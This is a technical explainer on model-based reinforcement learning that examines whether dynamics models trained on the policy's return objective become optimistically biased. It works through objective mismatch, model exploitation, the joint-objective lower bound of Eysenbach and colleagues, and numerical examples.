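# Whether a Dynamics Model Trained on the Policy's Objective Learns to Flatter the Policy

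## Learned dynamics models and the idea of training them on return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a predictive model of its environment and improves its behaviour partly or wholly on experience that the model generates. Most methods fit this model to recorded data. A smaller group trains it on the same objective as the agent's behaviour, which is to obtain high reward. This addresses a weakness of the usual approach, but it can also make the model's predictions overly optimistic.

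### States, actions and return

At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s'. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities p(s'|s,a) of each next state given the current state and action. The agent does not have access to these probabilities, only to transitions sampled from them. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

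The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's *real return* is the expected value of that sum when the policy acts in the environment. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward. It gives the worth of a single action as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')], with s' drawn from p(s'|s,a).

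A *dynamics model* is a learned distribution q(s'|s,a) used in place of p. Replacing p with q in the formula changes Q(s,a) by γ times the resulting error in the average value of the next state. The *imagined return* of a policy is its expected discounted reward inside the model, calculated with the ordinary reward.

### The usual loop

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic algorithm that repeats three steps. The agent acts in the environment and stores the transitions, the algorithm updates the model on the stored data, and it then updates the policy using the model. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Dyna architecture of 1990. In recent forms, such as Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, the policy learns from imagined rollouts (runs that the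 model generates), and the algorithm does not query the environment during a policy update.

The algorithm usually updates the model by *likelihood training*, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible under q by maximising the average of log q(s'|s,a) over the stored data. This objective does not include reward. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width for the next state, likelihood training minimises the squared prediction error. With unlimited data, it minimises the KL divergence from p to q, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another.

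The justification for leaving reward out is the simulation lemma. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, the gap between imagined and real return is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the square root of the model's average KL error on the data, the other with the square root of how far the policy has moved from the policy that collected the data. An accurate model and a policy that stays close to the data-collecting one therefore keep the gap small together. But both terms are multiplied by a factor containing 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Timor and colleagues checked a related bound on 525 small test problems. It held every time, but at the median it overstated the true gap about 65-fold. Bounds of this kind show that perfect accuracy is enough, but they are little help in predicting which of two imperfect models will produce the better policy.

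### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem and tested it experimentally in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch means that the model is trained to maximise predictive accuracy while the policy is trained to maximise return, and that improving accuracy need not improve return. They compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models of cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 models of half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). When they measured likelihood on expert trajectories, more accurate models tended to yield higher reward, with wide scatter. They found no clear trend on data from across the whole state space. On cartpole, reward also peaked and then declined during training while likelihood on held-out data was still rising slowly.

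They then deliberately searched for a bad model. Starting from a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176, they adjusted the weights of its last layer, about 1% of all parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. This adversarial search shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them, so the scatter across thousands of ordinary models is more worrying.

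A model can also have low likelihood and still be useful. In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) obtained models that had lower likelihood than a randomly initialised one but still supplied useful targets for learning values. They attribute this to limited capacity. A model too small to represent everything must get something wrong, and likelihood training does not account for which errors matter for the task. When they tightly restricted the size of the model's parameters in a problem with two states and two actions, training on return gave a better policy than likelihood training.

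Researchers have tried several fixes. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the optimal trajectory, which helped with small datasets but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Other methods train the model to predict values correctly and let it ignore the rest of the next state. The most thorough fix removes the second objective. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observed that the usual loop trains the model on samples from the real dynamics but samples from the learned dynamics when using it. They proposed a *joint objective*, a single quantity that both the model and the policy are trained to increase. Any model update that raises this quantity also counts as progress for the policy.

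### Exploitation and flattery

*Model exploitation* is a policy's use of errors in a model to gain imagined return that it does not get in the environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example. Its agent learned to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game, and in some rollouts it moved in a way that extinguished fireballs already in flight, which does not work in the real game. *WoVR* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies in a learned video model, reports the same problem. Prediction errors build up over long rollouts until the model shows an unfinished task as completed, and training then optimizes the policy for these false successes.

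*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return in the environment. The paper proves that exploitability is close to universal in problems with finitely many states and actions. Once the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, a model either puts all policies in the same order by return as the environment or reverses at least one pair, leaving aside degenerate cases in which every policy earns the same return. Considering only near-optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

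The paper also bounds the size of these reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest transition error is δ, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε as long as 1/(1−γ) is below √(ε/δ). For δ = 0.001, this allows reversals of up to 0.1 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, and up to 10 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100. Exploitation is therefore mild at short horizons, which fits a measurement in *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planning method that looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. Predicted and actual returns differed little, though the test covered only one task, the swing-up of a two-link pendulum.

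In all these cases the errors are accidental. They remain after likelihood training because data were scarce or the model was too small, and some happen to favour the policy. The policy's optimiser then finds and exploits the favourable ones. The model's own training does not reward these errors, and training on new data from the exploited region penalises them.

A *flattering* model, called optimistic in the literature, assigns high-return outcomes more probability than they have in the environment. The average value of the next state is therefore higher under the model q than under the environment p. When the model's parameters are trained on a score that includes imagined return, this bias raises the score, so training produces it even where data are plentiful and the model is large enough to be exact. Eysenbach and colleagues show the effect in a grid world where random noise pushes the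 agent towards each neighbouring square with equal probability. In the jointly trained model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal.

The technical difference between the two faults can be very small. *Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019) describes the original Dreamer agent, whose policy learns from gradients that pass through the dynamics model. The algorithm holds the model fixed during this step, so the gradients change only the policy. If it also applied them to the model's parameters, the same computation would train the model to predict higher values.

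A gap between imagined and real return does not show which fault caused it, and training on a joint objective does not always widen the gap. On a simulated drawer-opening task, Eysenbach and colleagues compared a variant of their method with MBPO, a standard algorithm that uses likelihood training. MBPO's value estimates became very large, which they take as a sign of exploitation, while the variant's estimates stayed more accurate. The result comes from one task and their explanation is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that likelihood training is safer.

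### Where the score is computed

"Training the model for return" can refer to two procedures with very different incentives. In one, the algorithm evaluates the model by how well the resulting policy does in the environment. Nikishin and colleagues take this approach. In their method, the model's parameters determine the best action values inside the model, these values determine a policy, and the policy earns some real return. The implicit function theorem lets them differentiate through these steps and adjust the model to raise real return. They also give a version that replaces the return with a check of the action values against the environment's own rewards and transitions. For larger problems, this check can use recorded data.

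*DRILL* (2026) applies the idea to learned video models. It improves a policy by one step inside the model, then trains the model so that the updated policy gets a higher return in the target environment. According to the paper, the world model does not have to evaluate itself.

A false prediction does not directly raise such a score. If the model predicts a reward that the environment does not give, a policy that pursues it does badly and the score falls. The model may still be inaccurate, because many different models lead to the same good policy. Nikishin and colleagues show one that differs considerably from the true environment yet gives the same optimal values. Its errors persist because they do not make the policy worse.

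This protection requires fresh interaction or reliable recorded data to judge the policy in the environment, and the algorithm has to differentiate through the policy's own improvement. Eysenbach and colleagues compute the score inside the model instead, and they list avoiding this differentiation among their method's advantages. But the model then generates the outcomes over which the score is averaged. It can therefore flatter the policy, because shifting probability towards good outcomes immediately raises the reward part of the score, whether or not the policy has improved.

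A model trained on real data can still be optimistic about the policy. Wei and colleagues describe a 2021 method that fits the model to recorded trajectories but weights each by its return, which makes the model optimistic. The safeguard is to score what the policy actually achieves. Some designers want the optimism, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds it to Dreamer's loss to encourage exploration.

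### Three quantities to keep apart

The model's transition probabilities, the imagined return, and the value of the joint objective are different quantities that are easy to confuse when discussing optimistic models. The imagined return differs from the value of the joint objective because the objective usually includes more than reward. In *Mismatched No More*, for example, the objective takes the logarithm of the reward and adds a *realism penalty*, log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a), which lowers the objective when the model favours transitions that are rare in the environment.

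A small example shows how they differ. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 4 or an outcome worth 1, so the real return is 2.5. For this single step, the joint objective is the model's average of log return plus realism penalty. The table shows the exponential of this objective so that it can be compared with the returns.

| Model's probability of the better outcome | Imagined return | Joint objective, converted | Real return |
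|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With the accurate model, the probabilities and the imagined return are right, but the joint objective is too low. At 0.8, the probabilities are wrong and the imagined return is more than a third too high, but the joint objective matches the real return exactly. The objective also peaks there, so training would move the model away from the true probabilities and stop at 0.8. This agrees with the general solution that Eysenbach and colleagues derive, in which the best model multiplies each trajectory's true probability by its return and rescales. They also prove that their objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of real return, so the third column never exceeds the fourth.

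A model's probabilities can also be wrong while the imagined return is right. If two next states have the same value, shifting probability between them does not change the return. An accurate imagined return therefore does not prove that the model is accurate, and a trustworthy joint objective does not prove that either one is accurate. Without the realism penalty, the joint objective in the example is just the average log return. Converted back from logs, it rises from 2.0 for the accurate model to about 3.0 in the middle row and 4.0 in the bottom row, where the model rules out the worse outcome.

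## What happens when nothing ties the model to data

*Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that chooses the policy and the dynamics model together to maximise imagined return minus a discrepancy term, which measures how badly the model predicts recorded runs. The discrepancy term makes the model fit the data, and without it the algorithm would train the model on imagined return alone.

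### The gradient for the model's parameters

The probability of an imagined run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability π(a|s) for the action and the model's probability q(s'|s,a) for the next state. Imagined return J is the average of the run's return R under these probabilities. To differentiate J with respect to the model's parameters φ, one uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the log q terms contain φ. The result is

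∇φ J = E[ R · Σ ∇φ log q(s'|s,a) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of a run and the average over runs that the model generates. *Optimistic World Models* uses this gradient to add optimism on purpose. The same steps give the gradient for the policy's parameters θ:

∇θ J = E[ R · Σ ∇θ log π(a|s) ].

The second formula is the standard policy gradient, which makes an action more probable when high returns follow it. The first formula does the same for next states, so the model is mathematically a second policy whose "actions" are next states.

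Likelihood training also follows ∇φ log q(s'|s,a), but it averages over recorded transitions and weights them equally. Here the transitions come from the model and are weighted by return, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether an outcome ever occurred in the environment. The formula also assumes a fixed reward function. If the model learned its rewards from this score too, it could raise the score by predicting higher rewards.

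Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) proved an equivalent result, the P-gradient theorem, in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*. They weight each next state by U(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + γV(s'), the expected return from taking action a in state s and landing in s'. Subtracting the model's average of U for that action, Q(s,a), leaves the gradient unchanged and makes it clear that training raises the probability of next states that are better than this average and lowers the probability of the rest. They developed the theorem for adjustable environments, such as a racing car with settings for stability and engine boost. Changing the transitions in such an environment improves the real return, whereas the same update to a learned model changes only its predictions.

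### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a policy chooses once between a risky action and a safe one, and then the episode ends. The risky action has a 0.2 probability of leading to outcome G, which has reward 10, and a 0.8 probability of leading to outcome B, which has reward 1. Its real expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The safe action always gives a reward of 4, so the best policy takes it.

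Suppose the model predicts the outcome of the safe action correctly and gives G probability q(G), or q for short, after the risky action. A single parameter φ sets this probability through the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. The imagined return of the risky action is then 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q, and its slope with respect to φ is 9q(1 − q).

The general formula gives the same answer. The model generates G with probability q, and G contributes 10 × (1 − q). It generates B with probability 1 − q, and B contributes 1 × (−q). Weighted by these probabilities, the contributions sum to 9q(1 − q).

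| q(G) | Imagined return of the risky action | Slope | Better action inside the model | Real return of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (accurate) | 2.8 | 1.44 | safe | 4 |
| 1/3 | 4.0 | 2.00 | tie | 2.8 or 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.25 | risky | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.81 | risky | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | risky | 2.8 |

The slope is positive at the accurate model and stays positive until q(G) reaches 1. There is no realism penalty here to create a stopping point in between. Training raises the best imagined return from 4 to 10, while the policy's real return falls from 4 to 2.8.

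The slopes in the table assume that the policy takes the risky action. If it does so with probability 0.1, each slope is a tenth as large, since the prediction affects only runs where the policy takes that action. At the start, the two gradients work against each other, because the policy moves towards the safe action while the model's forecast for the risky one becomes more favourable.

Suppose the policy also has one sigmoid parameter, starts with equal probability on each action, and learns at the same rate as the model. The probability of the risky action first falls from 50% to about 47%. By then q(G) has reached 1/3, which reverses the policy's gradient, and training moves towards the risky action and an imagined return of 10.

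If the algorithm optimised the policy fully before the first model update, the policy would settle on the safe action, and the slope for the risky prediction would be close to zero. This protection is fragile because Dreamer and similar agents reward the policy for staying somewhat random, which keeps the slope above zero.

### Choosing next states in optimistic planning

The idea of a model that selects outcomes appeared in planning theory long before it appeared in deep learning. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presented UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best environment consistent with its data. To find that environment, UCRL2 combines all the plausible ones into a single decision process with extended actions, each of which pairs an ordinary action with one of the transition distributions that the data still allow.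 Solving this larger problem yields both a policy and an optimistic model. In the version that *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) describes, an extended action is a pair (a,s'), which means taking action a and shifting all the remaining uncertainty towards next state s'.

Luo and colleagues point out that maximising imagined return jointly over policy and model is also a reinforcement learning problem with extended actions. UCRL2 differs by constraining the model. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies can sum to at most a set distance d. UCRL2 adds d/2 to the probability of the most valuable next state and takes the same amount from the least valuable ones. In the risky/safe example, an observed frequency of 0.2 and a distance of 0.2 would give q(G) = 0.3 and an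 imagined return of 3.7, so the planner would still prefer the safe action. Without a constraint, every distribution is allowed, and the extended action amounts to picking the next state.

A planner can make this mistake even with an accurate model. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) gives an example in which one action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and another returns 6 or 4. The expected returns are 0 and 5. Trajectory Transformer, a planning method that predicts actions and states as one sequence, searches for the sequence with the highest return, so it finds the one ending in 10 and takes the first action. The model's probabilities are correct, but the search treats a lucky transition as something the agent can select. Villaflor and colleagues note that in driving, this amounts to assuming that other road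 users will cooperate. Training the model on imagined return builds the same assumption into its probabilities, so even a planner that averages correctly over outcomes is misled.

### Longer problems and the loss of differences between actions

When a problem lasts many steps, the best unconstrained model sends every action in every state to the same next state, the one with the highest value V(s'). The weight of a next state is r(s,a) + γV(s'), and the first term does not depend on s', so the current state and action do not change which next state is best. Metelli and colleagues use the term "greedy model" for a model that always moves to the next state with the highest weight.

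The value of an action then becomes r(s,a) + γV_max, where V_max is the value of that best state. All actions share the second term, so a policy trained in this model learns to consider only immediate reward. If reward is rare, it learns even less. In a corridor with a reward of 1 per step at the goal, nothing elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 10. In the real environment, a state nine steps away is worth about 3.9 under the best policy, and walking away from the goal lowers the return. In the degenerate model, both directions lead to the goal in one step, so both are worth 9 and the policy's gradient is zero.

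Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s, s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, measured a related effect. They define the value of moving from s to a neighbouring state s' and then always continuing to the best neighbour. In a deterministic environment, this gives the same optimal values as ordinary learning, because some action leads to each neighbour. They then made an 11×11 grid slippery. At 100% slippage every move was random, yet the learned values resembled those of the grid without slipping. They call the result a "best possible scenario value". The experiment allowed only transitions that can occur, so optimism made the values independent of the agent's choices without relying on impossible events.

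Metelli and colleagues keep the environment's settings out of the agent's action set for a similar reason. An agent that could also choose those settings would learn a distribution over moves from state to state, and the policy's contribution could no longer be separated from the environment's. This separation is essential for a learned model because only the policy carries over to real use.

### Where the model has most room to drift

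In a random environment, a model can flatter the policy without ever predicting an impossible event. Suppose a rule limits the model to next states that can really follow each action. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one such state, so the model has to be correct. The model can still shift probability among the real outcomes when the environment is random. Because of the sigmoid, predictions change fastest when they are uncertain. In the risky/safe example, the slope is 2.25 at q(G) = 0.5 but only 0.09 at q(G) = 0.01, so a prediction that G is almost impossible changes slowly at first, though always in the same direction.

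Flexible models can even produce fictitious transitions. Edwards and colleagues trained a neural network to output the next state with the highest estimated value. Because the output is a single state, training can use the chain rule to differentiate through the value function, find which small change in the predicted state would raise the value, and adjust the network to make that change. The network receives the current state but no action, so a separate model, trained on data, predicts which action should produce the proposed transition.

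The experiments compared the method with and without a consistency check, which passes the proposed state through models trained on recorded transitions and uses the next state they return. Without the check, four of five runs on the grid failed to produce a good value function, the values were far too high, and the predicted path ran along the diagonal and off the grid. This version solved none of the simulated robot tasks. With the check, the method matched TD3, a strong standard algorithm, on several tasks but did poorly on two of the walking tasks.

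The experiment differs from training purely on imagined return, because Edwards and colleagues learned the value function partly from real transitions. The value function's errors in regions without data probably explain why some predictions fell outside the grid. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a network trained only to reach valuable states will predict states that the agent cannot reach.

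The model has the most freedom at state-action pairs without data, even when the method uses data elsewhere. In UCRL2, the distance allowed between the optimistic model and the estimates from data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10,000 steps of experience and a confidence parameter of 0.05, the optimistic model can move all the probability to the best state until the agent has tried the action about 500 times in the current state. After 2,000 tries it can still move half. These bounds are cautious, but any method that relies on recorded transitions faces the same difficulty where data are scarce. *Optimistic World Models* cites a classical result that if a model is trained on likelihood and the policy is always chosen as if the current model were correct, the data guarantee correct predictions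 in the long run only for the actions that the final policy takes.

### What limits the drift without data

Restricting the model class limits how high the imagined return can go. Metelli and colleagues consider models that are weighted averages of a fixed set of transition models, which suits a car with a few adjustable settings. In the risky/safe example, if the fixed models give G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, no average exceeds 0.3, so the imagined return of the risky action is at most 3.7 and the policy keeps the safe action. If the higher probability is 0.4 instead, the imagined return can reach 4.6 and the policy switches to the risky action. The restriction helps only if it is tight compared with the difference in return between the actions, and choosing it requires knowing the environment fairly well.

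Shared parameters can also limit the model's optimism. If one parameter sets the slipperiness of every surface, a change that makes a fall less likely in one place may prevent a helpful slide elsewhere, and the two effects partly cancel. But sharing can also spread optimism from states the policy visits often to states it rarely visits. The networks of Edwards and colleagues shared their parameters across the whole grid, but some of their predictions still fell outside it.

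Early stopping limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Starting from the accurate model, with a policy that takes the risky action and a step size of 0.1, q(G) passes 1/3 on the fifth update and 0.9 on the twenty-second. If training stopped after four updates, the risky action would still look slightly worse than the safe one, at about 3.9 against 4. Imagined return rises at every update, so it can't be used to identify this stopping point. Identifying it requires recorded outcomes or a test of the policy in the environment.

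## What a lower bound on real return guarantees

The realism penalty limits how far training can push the model to flatter the policy. With this penalty, the joint objective of Eysenbach and colleagues is a lower bound on the logarithm of real return, so raising the objective also raises the guaranteed minimum real return. But the model that maximises the objective still exaggerates good outcomes, and a higher guaranteed minimum does not always mean a better policy.

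### The bound for a single step

Suppose a decision leads to outcome x with probability p(x) in the environment and q(x) in the model, and that the return R(x) of every outcome is positive. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns the real return into an average over the model's outcomes:

E_p[R] = Σ p(x)R(x) = Σ q(x) · p(x)R(x)/q(x) = E_q[pR/q].

The subscripts show which probabilities each average uses. The ratio p/q corrects for outcomes that the model generates too often or too rarely.

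The next step takes logarithms and applies Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log p − log q].

The right-hand side is the joint objective for one step. The inequality holds for any q. If the model rules out a possible outcome, the sum on the right omits a positive contribution and the inequality still holds. If the model allows an impossible outcome, log p is minus infinity, and so is the objective.

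The gap between the two sides has an exact form:

log E_p[R] − E_q[log R + log p − log q] = KL(q‖q*), where q*(x) = p(x)R(x)/E_p[R].

The KL divergence on the right is zero only when q equals q*, so the objective peaks at q*, where it equals the logarithm of real return. q* matches the environment only if all possible outcomes have the same return. For any action with an uncertain return, an accurate model scores below this maximum, and training makes it less accurate.

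### The risky action under the full objective

In the earlier example, the risky action leads to outcome G (reward 10) with probability 0.2 and to outcome B (reward 1) with probability 0.8, while the safe action always gives 4. The best model has q(G) = 0.2 × 10 / 2.8 ≈ 0.714. The converted objective in the table is again the exponential of the original objective.

| q(G) | Imagined return of the risky action | Joint objective, converted | Choice by ordinary reward | Choice by joint objective |
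|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (accurate) | 2.80 | 1.58 | safe | safe |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.53 | risky | safe |
| 0.714 (best) | 7.43 | 2.80 | risky | safe |
| 0.9 | 9.10 | 2.53 | risky | safe |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 2.00 | risky | safe |

The risky action's real return is 2.8 in every row, and the converted objective never exceeds it. At the best model, the realism penalty takes 1.27 from the score of the lucky outcome G and adds 1.03 to the score of the unlucky outcome B, which leaves both at log 2.8. Under the full objective, the risky action therefore scores log 2.8 and the safe action log 4, so a policy trained on it takes the safe action. Under the ordinary reward in the same model, the risky action scores 7.43 and the safe action 4, so a policy trained on that reward takes the risky action and gets a real return of 2.8.

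The model overstates the risky action's return even though the bound holds with equality, and the bound does not limit the size of the overstatement. The imagined return, which is the average of R under q*, is E_p[R²]/E_p[R]. This equals the real return plus the ratio of the return's variance to its mean. If G had probability 0.01 and reward 1,000, the real return would be about 11 and the imagined return about 910, but the objective would still equal the logarithm of the real return. Choosing actions by their ordinary reward inside this model therefore favours those with widely varying returns.

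Other methods also use models to get lower bounds, but usually by making the model pessimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work which treats model learning as a game tends to give the model and the policy opposing objectives. Their method trains both on the same objective, which includes a penalty that offsets the model's optimism.

### The discounted theorem

Eysenbach and colleagues extend the bound to long runs by rewriting the discounted return as a single payment. Suppose a run stops at each step with probability 1−γ and pays only the reward of the step H at which it stops. The probability of stopping at step H is (1−γ)γ^H, so the expected payment is 1−γ times the discounted return. Dividing by 1−γ gives

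real return = 1/(1−γ) · E_H E_p[r(s_H, a_H)],

where E_H averages over stopping times and E_p over runs in the environment.

The proof then applies Jensen's inequality twice. The first application moves the logarithm inside the average over stopping times. The second repeats the one-step argument for each stopping time, with whole runs in place of single outcomes. This adds the logarithm of the run's real probability minus the logarithm of its probability under the model. The starting-state and policy factors are the same in both probabilities, so they cancel, leaving a sum of realism penalties, one per transition.

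The last step averages over stopping times again. The reward at step t counts only if the run stops there, which has probability (1−γ)γ^t. The penalty at step t counts whenever the run gets that far, which has probability γ^t. The theorem follows:

log(real return) ≥ E_q[Σ γ^t r̃(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

with the augmented reward

r̃(s,a,s') = (1−γ) log r(s,a) + log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a) − (1−γ) log(1−γ).

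The last term is a constant that converts an average reward into a discounted sum. The proof also includes an unnecessary penalty for the transition after the reward is received. This penalty is zero or negative on average, so the bound may be lower than it needs to be, but it is still valid.

The objective multiplies the logarithm of each reward by 1−γ but does not scale the penalty for distorting a transition. At γ = 0.99, each later log reward therefore has a weight of only one hundredth, so distorting a transition raises the objective only if it improves many later rewards.

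The theorem holds for every model and policy. It does not require an accurate model, a model class that contains the true dynamics, or a policy close to the one that collected the data. Eysenbach and colleagues believe it is the first global lower bound of this kind for model-based reinforcement learning. They note that the imagined return, which most methods use to train the policy, is not a lower bound on real return.

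### Conditions on the rewards and the probability ratio

The theorem requires positive rewards, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A task that gives reward only at the goal therefore needs a small reward everywhere else, and the size of that reward affects the result. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the best model, because it shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy and model. Adding a constant to all rewards does change the best model. If every reward in the risky/safe example were 100 higher, the best model would have q(G) = 0.2 × 110 / 102.8 ≈ 0.214, close to the true probability of 0.2.

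Adding a constant to the reward can reduce flattery, although Eysenbach and colleagues do not propose it. In a task that never ends, the constant leaves the ranking of policies by real return unchanged. If episodes can end early, it rewards the agent for staying alive and changes the task.

The theorem also requires the exact ratio of p to q, which the agent does not have. The method estimates this ratio with a classifier, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may not be a lower bound if the classifier is not optimal. The theorem further requires the true rewards in the objective, but the practical algorithm predicts them with a separate network.

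### The model that maximises the discounted objective

Let V(s') be the expected sum of augmented rewards from state s' onward. The part of the objective that depends on the prediction at a single state and action is

E_q[γV(s') + log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a)].

This has the same form as the one-step objective, with γV(s') in place of log R. Its maximum is therefore

q*(s'|s,a) ∝ p(s'|s,a) · exp(γV(s')).

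The best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's discounted future augmented value. The result depends only on the current state and action, so an ordinary dynamics model can represent it. The algorithm can also use this expression to train the model on single transitions, without differentiating through long rollouts. The loss derived in the appendix includes the factor γ, which the main text omits.

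The model overstates the chance of a good outcome more when the benefit lasts longer. Suppose a transition leads to a good state with probability 0.2, and γ = 0.99. If the good state gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a single step, and the future is otherwise the same, the best model raises the probability to only 0.204. If the reward is 10 instead of 1 forever, the best model raises it to about 0.71. In a deterministic environment, the best model is exact.

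This exponential formula differs from the earlier trajectory formula, in which the best model gives each run τ a probability proportional to p(τ)R(τ). The two formulas agree for a single step. In their main text, Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the trajectory formula for longer runs to the discounted objective, but the proof they cite covers a more complicated variant.

A small example shows that the distinction matters. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in the starting state. It then moves with probability 0.2 to a state that gives a reward of 10 at every step forever, and otherwise to one that gives 1 at every step forever. The real return is 3.8. The trajectory formula assigns the high-reward state a probability of 0.58, where the discounted objective's converted value is 2.76. The objective peaks at a probability of 0.44, where its converted value is 2.86, so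 the trajectory formula does not maximise it. Even this maximum is well below the real return, while the imagined return at the same probability is 5.97.

### A tight variant without an algorithm

The variant replaces the fixed stopping probabilities with learned ones. The proof treats the run and its stopping time as one random outcome, so it needs Jensen's inequality only once and can close the gap completely. The best stopping probabilities within a run are proportional to γ^t r(s_t,a_t), which puts most of the weight on the steps that contribute most to the return. With these weights, the objective reduces to

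E_q[log p(τ) − log q(τ) + log R(τ)].

This is the one-step objective applied to whole runs. The distribution that maximizes it is p(τ)R(τ) divided by the real return, and at that distribution the objective equals the logarithm of the real return.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the model may need information about earlier steps to match this distribution, because R(τ) includes rewards the agent has already received. Ignoring discounting, the best q(G) is 0.714 if the agent has collected nothing before the risky action. If it has already collected 100, the possible totals are 110 and 101, and the best q(G) falls to 0.214. A model that receives only the current state and action cannot make both predictions. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest recurrent networks or transformers, which can take earlier states as input, but did not test them.

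The proof also requires stopping probabilities that depend on the rewards in each run, so one schedule shared by all runs is generally not enough. It further requires changing the probabilities of actions and starting states, which a dynamics model does not control. If a policy chooses between the risky and safe actions with equal probability, its real return is 3.4. Even with the best predictions for both actions, the average of log 2.8 and log 4 corresponds to a return of only 3.35. Eysenbach and colleagues propose no algorithm for maximising the variant, so the exact match between objective and real return does not apply to the method they use.

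### A valid bound can prefer the worse policy

When a policy's score is a lower bound on its real return, a high score guarantees a high real return. The policy with the highest score may still not have the highest real return, because the gap between score and real return can differ from one policy to another.

Suppose γ = 0.5, the dynamics are deterministic and the model is exact. Policy A receives a reward of 4 at the first step and 0.1 at every later step. Policy B receives 1 at every step. The first step has half the total weight, so A's discounted average reward is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.05, against 1 for B. The realism penalties are all zero, so the objective depends only on the logarithms of the rewards. Exponentiating the scores gives √(4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63 for A and 1 for B. B therefore scores higher on the objective, although its real return is less than half of A's.

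| Policy | Real average reward | Joint objective, converted to an average | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, then 0.1 forever | 2.05 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| B: 1 forever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The bound is valid for both policies and exact for B. The error for A comes from moving the logarithm inside the average over stopping times, which replaces the ordinary average of the rewards with a geometric one. Very small rewards lower a geometric average much more than an ordinary one. Changing the model does not help, because any other prediction assigns probability to an impossible transition. An algorithm that started with A and maximised the objective would switch to B, raising the bound while real return fell.

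The tight variant would correct this ranking by giving about 98% of the weight to A's first step. Adding 10 to every reward would also correct it. The converted scores would then be about 11.9 for A and 11 for B, against real averages of 12.05 and 11.

Misranking can also occur in a single step if the model has not yet reached its best predictions. If the reward of G rises from 10 to 30, the risky action's real return becomes 6.8, making it the better choice. Under the accurate model, however, its converted score is only 1.97, so the policy takes the safe action for 4. Changing the forecast for the risky action then has no effect on the joint objective, and neither the policy nor the model can improve the objective alone. If the model reached its best prediction of q(G) ≈ 0.88, the risky action's score would rise to 6.8 and the policy would switch. The algorithm trains the model on recorded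 states and actions, so past attempts at the risky action can correct the forecast even when the current policy avoids it.

In this case, a flattering model ranks the two actions correctly under the full objective and an accurate one does not. With the ordinary reward, the accurate model would have ranked them correctly.

### The grid-world experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues used a 10×10 grid world with obstacles. In the task used to compare learning speed, a random move replaced the agent's action half the time. The agent received a reward of 0.001 per step and 10 at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and episodes of 200 steps. The exponential formula explains why the learned noise pointed towards the goal, since squares nearer the goal have higher values.

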